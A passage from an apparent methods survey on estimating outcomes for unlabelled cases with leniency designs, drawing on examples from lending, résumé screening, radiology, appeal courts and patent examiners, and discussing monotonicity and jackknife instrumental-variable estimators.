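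The remaining option is to collect more outcomes. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) ranks cases with hidden labels by how much each label would reduce uncertainty about a model's largest errors, relative to the cost of obtaining it. In loan data with deliberately hidden repayments, recovering about 16% of the labels in this order removed a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty at a fixed loss threshold, while recovering the same number at random removed 16%. But the method assumes that the outcomes already exist somewhere, as when a hospital traces patients treated elsewhere. A rejected applicant has no repayment record with the lender, so the lender would have to lend to some rejected applicants and accept the losses.

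### How few cases each officer has

The bounds require each officer's approval and default rates for each profile, and as the number of profiles grows, each rate is soon based on very few cases. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, each simulated officer had about 730 training loans. If the applicants fell into 20 equally common profiles, each officer would have about 37 cases per profile, including rejected applicants. A typical examiner at the British lender saw 179 applicants at a branch, which would be about 9 per profile.

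If A and B each had 37 cases, the exact formula's estimate of 53% would have a standard error of about 28 percentage points. The bounds are less noisy, but sampling error tends to make the range between them too narrow, as it did in New York. If ten officers all had A's true rates, the correct range would be 30 points wide. With 37 cases per officer, chance differences between the officers would shrink the estimated range to about 7 points on average.

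Chen and colleagues use regressions, which borrow information from similar profiles. This reduces noise, but the regression must describe each officer's behaviour well. Lee and colleagues use one part of the data to choose which officer's records to rely on and another to estimate coverage, so that a lucky run of cases doesn't count twice. A lender could also combine the records of officers with similar approval rates to get more cases in each profile. But these officers may approve different people, and averaging their records would remove the disagreements that narrow the range.

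## Résumé screeners at a large employer

Unlike a lender, an employer can learn more about the applicants it usually rejects by interviewing some of them, without hiring them. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) built an algorithm that selects some applicants for interview partly because the firm has seen few people like them. They used differences in leniency between résumé screeners to test whether following the algorithm would lead to more hires.

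### The screeners and the label

The employer is a Fortune 500 company in the United States. The data cover 88,666 applications for jobs in data science and in business, data and financial analysis, made between January 2016 and April 2019. Full-time recruiters screened the applications using only the information submitted online, without meeting the applicants. They chose about 5% for an interview, and the company hired about 10% of those.

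The main label is whether an applicant would receive and accept a job offer if interviewed. A second label counts all offers, including those the applicant turned down. Both are missing for the 95% of applicants who had no interview. Both labels also depend on the company's own judgement, so they do not measure how well someone would do the job. Of the nearly 49,000 people who applied in 2016 and 2017, only 296 had performance ratings, too few to train a model.

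### Three ways to choose applicants

All three algorithms start from the same kind of model, a logistic regression trained on the 2,617 people interviewed in 2016 and 2017. It predicts the chance of a hire from education, work history, type of job, race and gender. The researchers then applied the algorithms to 39,947 applications from 2018 and 2019, selecting the same number of people as the screeners had selected.

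The static algorithm is trained only once. The updating algorithm retrains after every 100 applicants, adding the outcomes of the people it selected. The exploring algorithm also retrains, but ranks applicants by their predicted chance of being hired plus a bonus for being unusual. The published article compares only the updating and exploring algorithms, while Li and colleagues' 2021 working paper includes all three.

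For an applicant with recorded features $X$, the exploring algorithm's score at time $t$ is

$$s_t(X) = \hat E_t[Y^* \mid X] + \alpha\sqrt{(X-\bar X_t)'\,V_t^{-1}\,(X-\bar X_t)}, \qquad V_t=\sum_{j}(X_j-\bar X_t)(X_j-\bar X_t)'.$$

The first term is the predicted chance of a hire, and the square root is the bonus. $\bar X_t$ is the average of the features, and $V_t$ sums how much the people $j$ in the training data differ from that average. An applicant gets a large bonus for differing from the average in ways that few people in the training data do. The researchers set $\alpha$, the weight on the bonus, to 1.96, the number used for a 95% confidence interval.

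Suppose the only feature is whether an applicant has a theatre degree, and 50 of 1,000 past interviewees had one. The bonus adds 0.27 to the score of a theatre graduate and 0.01 to anyone else's. After the company interviews another 150 theatre graduates, their bonus falls to 0.13. The bonus shrinks whether or not the company hires them, because outcomes affect only the prediction.

The working paper uses a small example to show why retraining alone may not be enough. A company wants to interview anyone with at least a 30% chance of being hired. The true chance is 20% in group A and 40% in group B, but the training data contain only two people from A, one of whom was hired, and one from B, who was not. The static algorithm therefore estimates 50% for A and 0% for B, and always interviews the wrong group. The updating algorithm eventually learns that A's chance is below 30%, but it interviews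 someone from B only if the bonus is added; otherwise, its estimate for B stays at zero.

Because the study used past records, the algorithms could learn from a person they selected only if a screener had interviewed that person. If the exploring algorithm selected 50 theatre graduates and screeners had interviewed five of them, it would learn from only those five, so its bonus for theatre graduates would shrink too slowly. If the five were better than the other 45 in ways the records omit, its predictions would also be too high.

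### Applicants interviewed because of a lenient screener

The company assigned applicants to screeners at random. For each applicant, Li and colleagues measured the screener's leniency as the share of the screener's other applicants who were chosen for interview. They compared applicants for similar jobs in the same location and year. The test covers about 37,700 applications and the 54 screeners who each handled more than 50 applications. A screener at the 75th percentile of leniency chose 50% more applicants for interview than one at the 25th. Leniency was unrelated to applicants' race, gender, referrals or master's degrees.

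The researchers split applicants at the median score and applied the ratio for marginal cases to each half. The table shows the results for applicants whose interview depended on getting a lenient screener, with standard errors in brackets. The offer rates come from versions of the algorithms trained to predict offers.

| Marginal applicants | Hired | Offered a job | Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
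| Updating algorithm, low scores | 5.6% (1.3) | 11.1% (2.5) | 13.9% (1.9) |
| Updating algorithm, high scores | 8.5% (2.3) | 18.3% (3.3) | 4.5% (1.6) |
| Exploring algorithm, low scores | 6.3% (1.2) | 10.8% (2.2) | 6.9% (1.5) |
| Exploring algorithm, high scores | 8.5% (2.6) | 16.8% (3.4) | 9.8% (2.6) |

High-scoring marginal applicants got offers more often than low-scoring ones, by 7.2 percentage points with the updating algorithm and 6.0 with the exploring one. But if the estimates for the two halves are independent, each difference has a standard error of about 4 points, so neither is statistically significant. The differences in hiring are only about as large as their standard errors. The estimates point toward Li and colleagues' conclusion that following either algorithm for marginal applicants would increase hiring, but they are too imprecise to establish it or to show which algorithm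 is better.

The result for diversity is clearer for the updating algorithm, whose high-scoring marginal applicants were 9.4 percentage points less likely to be Black or Hispanic than its low-scoring ones. With the exploring algorithm, the high-scoring marginal applicants were 2.9 percentage points more likely to be Black or Hispanic, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

These estimates require monotonicity. Li and colleagues' 2024 version predicts each applicant's chance of an interview with strict screeners and with lenient ones, and reports a correlation of 0.69 between the two. The two groups of screeners had similar preferences, but a correlation of 0.69 is well short of a shared ranking, and the predictions use only recorded features.

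Hiring could also violate exclusion in a way that bail does not, because applicants compete for the same jobs. Suppose a strict screener sends five people to interview for one opening, and a lenient screener sends ten for another. If the company fills both jobs, each screener produces one hire, and the ratio implies a hire rate of zero for the five extra interviewees, however good they are. In the company's data, hire rates among interviewees did not fall as leniency rose, so this effect was probably not large.

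### Predicted hires and diversity across all selected applicants

The study's other methods suggest much larger gains. One uses only applicants who were interviewed and compares each algorithm with a model trained to predict the screeners' own choices. Among applicants whom only one of the two ranked in the top half, the company had hired 16.7% of those ranked there by the updating algorithm and 7.5% of those ranked there by the model of the screeners. For the exploring algorithm, the figures were 16.6% and 6.3%.

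Another method reweights interviewees by their recorded features to estimate the hire rate for everyone an algorithm would select. The table shows these estimates. The figures for the static algorithm come from the working paper, which used an earlier version of the analysis.

| Who selects | Predicted hire rate | Black or Hispanic | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 10% (actual) | 9.4% | 34% |
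| Static algorithm | 24% | under 3% | 42% |
| Updating algorithm | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

The working paper's introduction gives the static algorithm's hire rate as 24%, but its main text gives 36% and appears to have switched the static and updating algorithms. The published figure of 32% for the updating algorithm supports the introduction.

About 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic, so the exploring algorithm selected them at nearly twice their share of the pool. The rule doesn't reward diversity, but it gave Black and Hispanic applicants slightly larger bonuses on average. Work history explained more of the variation in bonuses than race or gender did. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the inputs, the Black and Hispanic share of selected applicants fell to 14%.

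The diversity figures can be calculated without the missing outcomes, unlike the predicted hire rates, which are about three to four times the 8.5% found for high-scoring marginal applicants. Some of this difference is expected, because "high-scoring" there means the top half of applicants, whereas the algorithms would interview only about the top 6%. The estimates may also be too high because reweighting assumes selection on observables.

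Li and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that screeners saw little beyond the recorded features, and that strict screeners' interviewees were no more likely to be hired than lenient screeners'. But if strict screeners were no better at choosing, the additional people whom lenient screeners interviewed should have been hired about as often as other interviewees. The estimated hiring rates for these additional people, 5.6% to 8.5%, are all below the overall rate of 10%. This could be chance, but screeners may have had some skill that the reweighting doesn't account for.

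Reweighting requires that no selected applicant had a near-zero chance of an interview, and the researchers report that none of their estimates were near zero. But according to the 2024 version, they trained their models on balanced samples, in which half of the people had the outcome being predicted. If they did not rescale the models' probabilities, the estimated chances of an interview would be much too high, and the check would provide little reassurance.

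### Applicants outside the test

The leniency test evaluates a modest change in policy, in which the company treats high-scoring applicants as if they had a lenient screener and low-scoring ones as if they had a strict one. It provides no evidence about applicants whom every screener would interview, or about the never-labelled ones whom every screener would reject. The never-labelled group was fairly small in the bail case but could include most applicants here. Even if a screener interviewed 30% of applicants, the hire rate for the whole pool could fall anywhere in a range 70 percentage points wide. The missing evidence matters most for the exploring algorithm, because it favours applicants with unusual records.

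### What happens when one algorithm replaces the screeners

If the company replaces its screeners with one algorithm that selects everyone above a fixed cut-off score for an interview, applicants with the same record always get the same decision. No one gets an interview because of a lenient screener, so there are no marginal cases, and the ratio becomes zero divided by zero.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines algorithms from the hiring company pymetrics. Each algorithm gives the same applicant the same result every time, so the researchers could calculate how 495 of the company's models would have treated each of 939 applicants, including for jobs they never applied for. The calculations don't show whether a rejected applicant would have done well in an interview.

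If the algorithm alone decides who gets an interview, using only recorded features, this removes one source of bias, because unrecorded impressions can no longer affect the decision. But everyone below the cut-off now has no chance of an interview, so reweighting cannot recover their outcomes. A better model might select some of these people, and the company would have no recent outcomes to check those choices against.

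The screeners' old records remain useful only while applicants and jobs stay similar. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports that résumés have become less informative, partly because applicants use language models to write them. A relationship estimated in 2018 between résumés and hiring may no longer hold.

### Random interviews and what they cost

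The company can get the missing outcome data by interviewing some rejected applicants at random. Because it sets each person's chance of an interview, it can weight their outcomes correctly without assuming monotonicity or selection on observables.

Suppose the employer has 10,000 applicants and can interview 500. It interviews the 450 with the highest scores and a random sample of 50 from the other 9,550. If the applicants ranked 451 to 500, whom the random sample replaces, had a 15% chance of being hired, and those in the random sample have a 4% chance, the employer loses about 5 or 6 hires. In return, it can estimate the hire rate among all the applicants it would otherwise reject, with a standard error of almost 3 percentage points.

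Such a sample is a poor way to test a more selective model. If a new model would select 250 of the 9,550 for interviews, the random sample will probably include only one or two of them. The company would learn more by drawing all 50 at random from those 250, giving each a 20% chance of an interview. The results would then apply only to the applicants on whom the two models differ.

The company could also randomise the cut-off by interviewing the top 4% of one random half of its applicants and the top 6% of the other. This recreates the difference between strict and lenient screeners, and it guarantees monotonicity because both halves use the same ranking. The company gives up little, since the additional interviewees are near the usual cut-off, but it learns nothing about applicants ranked lower.

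An exploration bonus is better suited to training a model than to checking one. It directs interviews to people about whom there is little data, but at any given time it still gives everyone with the same record the same decision. People with low predictions and small bonuses are never interviewed. In Li and colleagues' data, exploring also lowered the hire rate in the short run. If the reweighted estimates are right, the exploring algorithm's rate was 5 points below the updating algorithm's. The benefit appeared in simulations in which every selected applicant had a known outcome. When the researchers made Black applicants steadily more likely to be hired, the exploring algorithm detected the change much sooner. When they made Black or Hispanic applicants less likely to be hired, it kept selecting a few of them for interviews to continue learning.

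### Exploration in recent hiring systems

Some recent systems collect more information about applicants, but none of those described here interviews randomly chosen rejected applicants, which would reveal their labels. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes a prototype that shows recruiters a second list, made up of candidates whose ranking is very uncertain. Recruiters can adjust how many of these candidates they see. They still choose whom to pursue, so the outcomes would reflect their judgement as well as the algorithm's uncertainty.

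Aka and colleagues studied interviews conducted by an AI system, which make it easier to learn something about every applicant. In one experiment, they randomly assigned 1,108 applicants who had completed an AI interview to recruiters who saw the interview report or recruiters who did not. Of the applicants shortlisted with the report, 46% passed a final interview with a hiring manager, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. The final interview result was missing for everyone who was not shortlisted. The AI interview also shifted much of the work to applicants, who had to spend 30 to 40 minutes on it, and about 75% of those invited did not complete it.

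Choosing uncertain cases to label can create more work than choosing cases at random. In *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) used 300 synthetic CVs with known relevance to audit a tool that sorts CVs for academic hiring committees and learns from the CVs a committee labels. After 120 labels, a committee that labelled CVs at random had to read 69% of the pile to find 95% of the relevant candidates. When the tool chose the CVs it was least certain about, the committee had to read 82%, because most of those CVs were irrelevant. The labels were judgements of CVs rather than interview results, but an employer that interviews the applicants its algorithm is least certain about could have the same problem.

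## Doctors and judges who rank the same cases differently

The estimates for marginal borrowers and job applicants rely on monotonicity, the assumption that decision-makers rank cases the same way and differ only in their cut-offs. Those studies could not check this directly because only one person decided each case. Better evidence comes from emergency medicine, where a radiologist's missed diagnoses become known when patients return, and from appeal courts, where several judges vote on the same case.

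### How missed pneumonia comes to light

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) studies chest X-rays from the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. The main sample has 4.66 million X-rays taken between 1999 and 2015 and read by 3,199 radiologists. The decision is whether to diagnose pneumonia, and a diagnosis usually means prescribing antibiotics. A radiologist's leniency is the share of their patients who are diagnosed with pneumonia, although the treating physician also influences the diagnosis.

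Releasing a defendant on bail reveals the label, but treating a patient with antibiotics can hide it, because doctors often can't tell afterward whether the patient had pneumonia. A patient who goes home with untreated pneumonia is likely to get worse and come back. The researchers therefore counted a missed diagnosis when a patient was not diagnosed with pneumonia at the first visit but was diagnosed between 12 hours and 10 days later.

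This measure has errors because some patients go to other hospitals and others develop pneumonia only after the X-ray. Doctors may also be more willing to diagnose pneumonia at some return visits than at others. The main findings were similar when the researchers included only patients who relied on the veterans' system, and when they counted only missed cases serious enough to require a hospital stay.

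Whichever radiologist is on call usually reads the next X-ray, so the researchers compared radiologists within the same location, allowing for the hour, weekday and month. Suppose radiologist $a$ diagnoses more patients than radiologist $b$, and both rank patients alike. Then $a$ diagnoses everyone $b$ would, plus some others. Each additional patient who has pneumonia is one fewer miss for $a$, and each who doesn't have it makes no difference. If $\pi$ is the diagnosis rate and $m$ is the share of all patients whose pneumonia the radiologist misses, then

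$$-1 \;\le\; \frac{m_a-m_b}{\pi_a-\pi_b} \;\le\; 0.$$

Without its minus sign, this ratio is the share of marginal patients who have pneumonia.

### More diagnoses and more misses

Chan and colleagues found a ratio of +0.29 (standard error 0.03), meaning that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia in more patients also missed more cases of it. Taken literally, the estimate implies that −29% of the marginal patients had pneumonia, or that treating pneumonia makes people more likely to return with it.

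One possible explanation is that the radiologists who diagnosed most often had sicker patients. In the full sample, patients' recorded characteristics did predict slightly more misses for these radiologists. But in 44 locations where patients' ages were balanced across radiologists, this difference almost disappeared and the ratio rose to 0.34. None of the 1,024 combinations of controls for patients' characteristics that were tried brought the ratio close to zero.

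Less skilled readers can produce this pattern. Suppose two readers each see 1,000 similar patients, 50 of whom have pneumonia. Reader A is less skilled than reader B and diagnoses pneumonia in more patients to be safe.

| | Diagnosed, with pneumonia | Diagnosed, without pneumonia | Total diagnosed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 35 | 95 | 130 | 15 |
| Reader B | 45 | 35 | 80 | 5 |

The ratio is $(15-5)/(130-80) = +0.2$, which implies that a negative share of the marginal patients, −20%, have pneumonia. This happens because the formula treats A's 50 additional diagnoses as 50 additional patients, when A actually diagnoses 60 more healthy people than B and 10 fewer sick ones.

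The same problem would affect the evaluation of an algorithm. If an algorithm predicts a 5% risk of pneumonia for every patient, its squared error is 0.9025 for each patient with pneumonia and 0.0025 for each one without. The squared errors add up to 15.675 for the patients A leaves undiagnosed and 6.8 for those B leaves undiagnosed. B leaves 50 more people undiagnosed, so the formula gives an average squared error of $(6.8-15.675)/50$, or about −0.18, for the marginal patients, even though a squared error cannot be negative.

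An analyst who gets an impossible result can tell that something is wrong, but might not notice a milder violation. If A had caught 47 of the sick patients but missed some of the 45 whom B caught, the formula would still give a plausible 4%.

### Separating skill from threshold

Chan and colleagues built a model in which radiologists can differ both in how well they read an X-ray and in how readily they diagnose pneumonia. Each patient has an underlying severity $\nu$ that follows a bell curve, and has pneumonia if $\nu$ is above a cut-off $\bar\nu$. Radiologist $j$ sees only an imperfect signal of $\nu$. The correlation $\alpha_j$ between the signal and the severity measures the radiologist's skill. The radiologist considers a miss $\beta_j$ times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, and diagnoses pneumonia when the signal is above

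$$\tau_j = \frac{\bar\nu-\sqrt{1-\alpha_j^2}\;\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\dfrac{\beta_j}{1+\beta_j}\right)}{\alpha_j},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve.

The estimated skill averages 0.85 and ranges from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 0.93 at the 90th. The average radiologist considers a missed diagnosis 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary one. This radiologist should diagnose pneumonia whenever its probability is at least $1/(1+6.71)$, or 13%. A less skilled radiologist is less often sure that a patient is healthy, so the probability of pneumonia stays above 13% for more patients.

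The model estimates that 5.1% of patients have pneumonia. At that rate, the formula gives a radiologist at the 10th percentile of skill a diagnosis rate of about 11.8% and a miss rate of about 1.5%. For a radiologist at the 90th percentile who considers a miss just as bad, the rates are about 9.5% and 0.5%. The less skilled radiologist therefore diagnoses more patients and also misses more pneumonia.

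In simulations, giving every radiologist average skill reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in miss rates by 78%. Giving them all the same preferences instead reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on miss rates. These percentages depend on the assumed bell curves. The evidence that radiologists don't share a ranking is stronger, because the positive ratio is calculated directly from diagnosis and miss rates.

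The model also gives hospitals a reason to be careful about making radiologists more uniform. Requiring all of them to use the same threshold would have reduced unnecessary diagnoses but increased misses, and the overall result would have been worse when judged by how the average radiologist weighs the two errors. Combining the readings of two radiologists would have closed up to 35% of the gap between current performance and perfect diagnosis, an upper limit that assumes their errors are independent.

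### Methods that still work for the X-rays

The share of patients with pneumonia can be bounded even if radiologists rank patients differently. It must be at least a radiologist's miss rate, and at most the miss rate plus the diagnosis rate. In the example, A's records give a range of 1.5% to 14.5% and B's give 0.5% to 8.5%. Combining them narrows the range to 1.5% to 8.5%, which includes the true 5%. Chan and colleagues did the same with ten groups of radiologists and found a range of 1.5% to 7.3%.

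Contraction doesn't require one either but, as in the bail example, it can credit an algorithm with the first decision-maker's skill. If an algorithm added 50 diagnoses to reader B's, all for healthy patients, the combined diagnoses would still have only 5 misses, compared with A's 15.

### Several judges voting on the same case

Appeal courts offer a more direct way to study disagreement. *Monotonicity among Judges* (Sigstad, 2026) examines criminal cases in which every panel member voted. A judge's strictness is the share of cases in which that judge votes with the prosecution. A case violates monotonicity if a stricter judge votes for the defendant while a more lenient one votes with the prosecution. The table shows the results for three courts.

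| | São Paulo Appeal Court | Brazilian Superior Court | US Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges on a panel | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Cases | 1,306 | 76 | 1,516 |
| Monotonicity violated | 35% | 49% | 42% |
| Average monotonicity violated | 11% | 9% | 4% |
| Total negative weight | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The violation rates are for cases on which judges disagreed. Monotonicity fails often in all three courts, although the usual statistical tests did not convincingly detect this in São Paulo or at the US Supreme Court. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, found a similar problem among Canadian judges who hear refugee appeals. Judges who approved the same share of claimants disagreed on 13% of all claimants, which could not happen if they ranked claimants the same way.

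### What average monotonicity permits

A study can tolerate many of these violations if a weaker condition, average monotonicity, holds. Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie proposed it in *Judging Judge Fixed Effects* (2023). In São Paulo, it requires that the judges who would vote with the prosecution in any given case are on average stricter than those who would not. This is the same as ordinary monotonicity when there are only two judges, but with more, a more lenient judge can sometimes vote with the prosecution when a stricter one would not.

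The condition matters because the usual instrumental variables estimate is a weighted average over cases. If $p_J$ is the overall strictness of a randomly chosen judge $J$, and $s_J$ is 1 when that judge would vote with the prosecution in a particular case and 0 otherwise, the weight on that case is

$$w=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p_J,s_J)}{\mathrm{Var}(p_J)}.$$

Average monotonicity means that no case has a negative weight. The five judges in one São Paulo courtroom voted with the prosecution in 42%, 59%, 71%, 73% and 83% of cases. The table shows three possible cases before them, assuming each judge is equally likely to get a case.

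| Judges voting with the prosecution | Average strictness of those voting with the prosecution | Average strictness of the others | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% only | 83% | 61% | 1.76 |
| 59% and 83% | 71% | 62% | 1.09 |
| 59% only | 59% | 67% | −0.67 |

The case in the second row violates monotonicity because the 59% judge treats it more harshly than the 71% and 73% judges do, but the 83% judge's harsh vote keeps its weight positive. In the third row, nothing offsets the 59% judge's vote, so the case enters the estimate with the wrong sign.

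Most violations in São Paulo were like the one in the second row. In cases that violated monotonicity, an average of only two of the ten possible pairs of judges were in the wrong order. The strictest and most lenient judges in a courtroom, whose votes influence the weights most, were in the wrong order in only 4.3% of cases. Comparing those two judges directly would therefore also be fairly safe.

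The total negative weight in São Paulo was 0.09. Suppose the outcome rate is 30% among cases with positive weights and 60% among cases with negative weights. The estimate would be $1.09 \times 30\% - 0.09 \times 60\%$, or 27.3%, an error of 2.7 percentage points even though one group's rate is twice the other's.

Under average monotonicity, the estimate is an average over marginal cases with unequal weights. Sigstad notes that cases get more weight when a moderate share of judges would vote with the prosecution, and that cases violating monotonicity get less. An algorithm's estimated loss will fall within the range of losses on the cases that contribute to it, but may differ from the average loss on the people a policy would affect.

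### Disagreements that panels hide

Judges on a panel may hide their disagreements. In São Paulo, one randomly assigned judge votes first in each case. When voting first, some judges side with the prosecution more often than others, which implies that two judges would disagree in at least 7% of cases. When two judges sat on the same panel, they disagreed in only 0.6% of cases. Having a peer who was 10 percentage points stricter raised a judge's chance of voting with the prosecution by about 3.5 points.

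Sigstad's violation rates can still be right if panels hide the same proportion of disagreements that fit the judges' usual order as of those that reverse it. But these proportions may differ. For example, if a lenient judge feels awkward about being the harshest member of a panel, the votes would understate how often monotonicity fails. The small estimated bias therefore depends on an assumption about hidden disagreements, which may make up more than nine tenths of the total.

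### Why radiologists and judges can give different answers

Sigstad's results are reassuring for the courts studied, but they don't carry over to radiologists. Diagnosing a patient can reduce misses or leave them unchanged, so only negatively weighted patients can make the ratio positive. A ratio of +0.29 requires their weights to total at least 0.29 in absolute value, more than three times the figure for São Paulo.

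The likely reason is that a radiologist's skill and leniency are related. Chan and colleagues show that average monotonicity can hold among many radiologists of different skill if those who diagnose more are neither more nor less skilled on average. But when a miss is much worse than an unnecessary diagnosis, less skilled radiologists have good reason to diagnose more people. The researchers expect problems wherever a decision requires expertise, people differ in that expertise, and one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

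Mungan (2026), in *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*, argues that average monotonicity can also fail among judges who weigh evidence rationally. In Mungan's model, it fails when the evidence is symmetric and the judges don't start with strong presumptions. The votes Sigstad studied are better evidence about real courts than a model is, but they come from panels, and a judge sitting alone might behave more like the judges in the model.

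The same disagreements distort the estimates more when decision-makers differ little in leniency. If the gaps between their leniencies are half as large, a case with the same pattern of decisions gets twice the weight, whether that weight is positive or negative. The São Paulo judges in the example range in leniency from 42% to 83%. Radiologists vary much less, from 8.9% of patients diagnosed at the 10th percentile to 12.3% at the 90th.

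*Are strict judges always strict?* (2026), BI Norwegian Business School's summary of Sigstad's study, calls the findings a "green light" for using random assignment of judges to evaluate legal and social policy. That is reasonable for courts where leniency varies widely and is unrelated to skill. Leniency does vary widely among New York's bail judges, whose release rates ranged from about 61% to 83% across the five groups in the contraction study. The hiring estimates are more doubtful, because screeners interviewed only about 5% of applicants and recruitment may depend heavily on skill.

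### Testing for heart attacks

Doctors face a similar decision when an emergency patient may be having a heart attack. They can test for a blocked artery, but the tests are costly and some carry risks. If they don't test, nobody learns what the test would have found. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) compares doctors' decisions with a machine-learning model's predictions. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues list the study among prominent applications of leniency designs.

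The researchers trained the model on the records of tested patients to predict whether a test would lead to treatment for a blockage. They found that doctors tested many patients with low predicted risk and did not test many with high predicted risk. The patients and model date from the 2010s, so the results describe the care and prediction methods of that period.

The overtesting is easier to establish because the tested patients have results. Doctors who did not test a high-risk patient may have seen something reassuring that the model did not account for. Later heart attacks and deaths provide some evidence, but they don't show whether a test would have helped.

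To address this, the researchers compared similar patients who arrived on shifts when staff tested a lot and on shifts when they tested little. If doctors are right to leave some high-risk patients untested, testing more of them should bring little benefit. But high-risk patients who arrived during shifts with more testing had better outcomes, which suggests that doctors had been missing people who needed tests.

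Suppose 1,000 patients flagged by the model arrive on high-testing shifts and another 1,000 arrive on low-testing shifts. Doctors test 400 patients in the first group, and 50 of the 1,000 die. They test 200 in the second group, and 60 of the 1,000 die. Because this comparison counts every flagged patient, tested or not, it is valid even if doctors on the two kinds of shift rank patients differently. But the shifts must differ only in testing. If the high-testing shifts also had better nurses or shorter waits, these could explain some of the 10 fewer deaths.

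Dividing the 10 deaths by the 200 additional tests gives 5 deaths prevented per 100 tests. This figure applies to the marginal patients only if monotonicity holds. If more skilled doctors test fewer people but choose them better, the calculation could go wrong as it did for the radiologists.

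## Patent examiners: measuring leniency and testing the assumptions

The ratio for marginal cases is easy to calculate for two judges with large caseloads. When there are hundreds of decision-makers with few cases each, the estimate can depend on how the analyst measures leniency. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show how to handle this by reanalysing a study of US patents. In *What Is a Patent Worth?* (2020), Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist asked whether startups invent more after their first patent application succeeds. The reanalysis covers 32,514 first applications, filed after 2001 and decided by 2013. Examiners approved 65% of them, and 40% of the startups later applied for another patent.

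The original question is about the effect of a patent, and no outcomes are missing, because a startup can apply again whether or not it got its first patent. The same estimator gives an algorithm's average error on marginal cases if the treatment is the decision that reveals the label and the outcome is the algorithm's error for labeled cases and zero for unlabeled ones, as in the two-judge example.

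### How a case's own decision affects measured leniency

The usual estimator, two-stage least squares, uses each examiner's approval rate in the data as the instrument. This measured leniency includes the decision in the case being analysed. If an examiner has five applications, approving one raises their measured leniency by 20 percentage points.

Suppose all examiners are equally lenient. They approve every strong application and reject every weak one. Patents have no effect on later inventions, but 50% of startups with strong applications apply again, compared with 20% of the others. By chance, one examiner gets four strong applications out of five and another gets one out of five. Their measured leniencies are 80% and 20%, and on average 44% and 26% of their startups will apply again. The ratio is

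$$\frac{44-26}{80-20} = 30\%.$$

This is the same 30-point difference an analyst would find by comparing startups that got patents with those that didn't. Random assignment hasn't removed the selection bias, because the examiners' apparent leniency comes entirely from the strength of their applications.

With real differences in leniency, the bias is smaller. Its size depends on the first-stage F statistic, which compares the variation in examiners' approval rates with the variation that chance alone would produce. The expected value of this statistic, $E[F]$, is 1 if all examiners are equally lenient. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give the approximation

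$$\text{bias of two-stage least squares} \approx \frac{\text{bias of ordinary regression}}{(1-R^2)\,E[F]},$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in decisions that examiners' true leniency explains, after accounting for the controls. This share is usually close to zero, so two-stage least squares keeps roughly $1/E[F]$ of the ordinary regression's bias. The approximation assumes that the amount of noise is similar across cases.

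Suppose examiners approve 65% of applications on average, their true approval rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and ordinary regression overstates the effect of a patent by 6 points. With 20 applications per examiner, $E[F]$ is about 1.9, and two-stage least squares still has about half of that bias, or 3 points. With 200 applications per examiner, $E[F]$ is about 10, and about a tenth of the bias remains, or 0.6 points. Adding more examiners with 20 applications each would not reduce the bias.

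When the outcome is an algorithm's error, the bias pulls the estimate towards the average error on labelled cases. In the two-judge example, the algorithm's squared error was 0.134 on the labelled cases and 0.298 on the marginal ones. If a court had many judges, similar errors and an $E[F]$ of 2, two-stage least squares would estimate the error on the marginal cases at roughly 0.2, making the algorithm look more accurate on those cases than it is.

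### Leaving the case out

The solution is to measure an examiner's leniency for each application using only the other applications. The unbiased jackknife instrumental variables estimator, or UJIVE, does this and also accounts for controls. For application $i$, let $\hat\ell_{-i}$ be the examiner's leniency relative to colleagues who could have received the same application, estimated without $i$. The estimated average error on marginal cases is then

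$$\frac{\sum_i D_i\,g(X_i,Y_i^*)\,\hat\ell_{-i}}{\sum_i D_i\,\hat\ell_{-i}}.$$

Replacing $D_i\,g(X_i,Y_i^*)$ with a startup's later outcome gives the effect of a patent.

*Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) lists at least 136 studies that use this kind of design. More than 90% of them leave out the case in question in some way when measuring leniency. The bias this is meant to remove can return if the researcher leaves the case out first and adjusts for controls afterwards, as an older method called JIVE does.

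Suppose examiners A and B work in the same technology group and have five applications each. B approves two. We want to measure A's leniency for one of A's applications. A approves two of the other four, so A's leave-one-out approval rate for that application is 50%, whatever A decides about it. JIVE then subtracts the group's average leave-one-out rate, which equals the group's ordinary approval rate and so includes the application we left out. The group's rate is 50% if A approves that application and 40% if A rejects it, so A's relative leniency is 0 percentage points in the first case and 10 in the second.

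UJIVE removes the controls first. A handles half of the group's applications, so the indicator for being assigned to A becomes $1-0.5=0.5$. The difference between A's and B's approval rates, calculated without the application, is 10 points. Multiplying the two gives a relative leniency of 5 points, whatever A decides on the application.

JIVE is usually biased in the opposite direction from ordinary regression, and the bias can be large when there are many controls. With an $E[F]$ of 2 and one control for every four examiners, JIVE's bias would be about a third as large as ordinary regression's.

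For leave-one-out estimators, Chyn and colleagues advise against the common practice of abandoning a design if its F statistic is below 10. They simulated courts with 100 judges who each heard 100 cases. When the judges hardly differed in leniency, about half of the 95% confidence intervals from simulations that passed the F test missed the true effect. Without this screening, no more than the expected 5% missed it. Chyn and colleagues suggest checking only that the leave-one-out measure is positively related to the judges' decisions.

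### How the patent estimates change

The table shows the estimated effect of a first patent on three later outcomes, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The third column uses the original study's measure of leniency, which is based on examiners' earlier approval rates.

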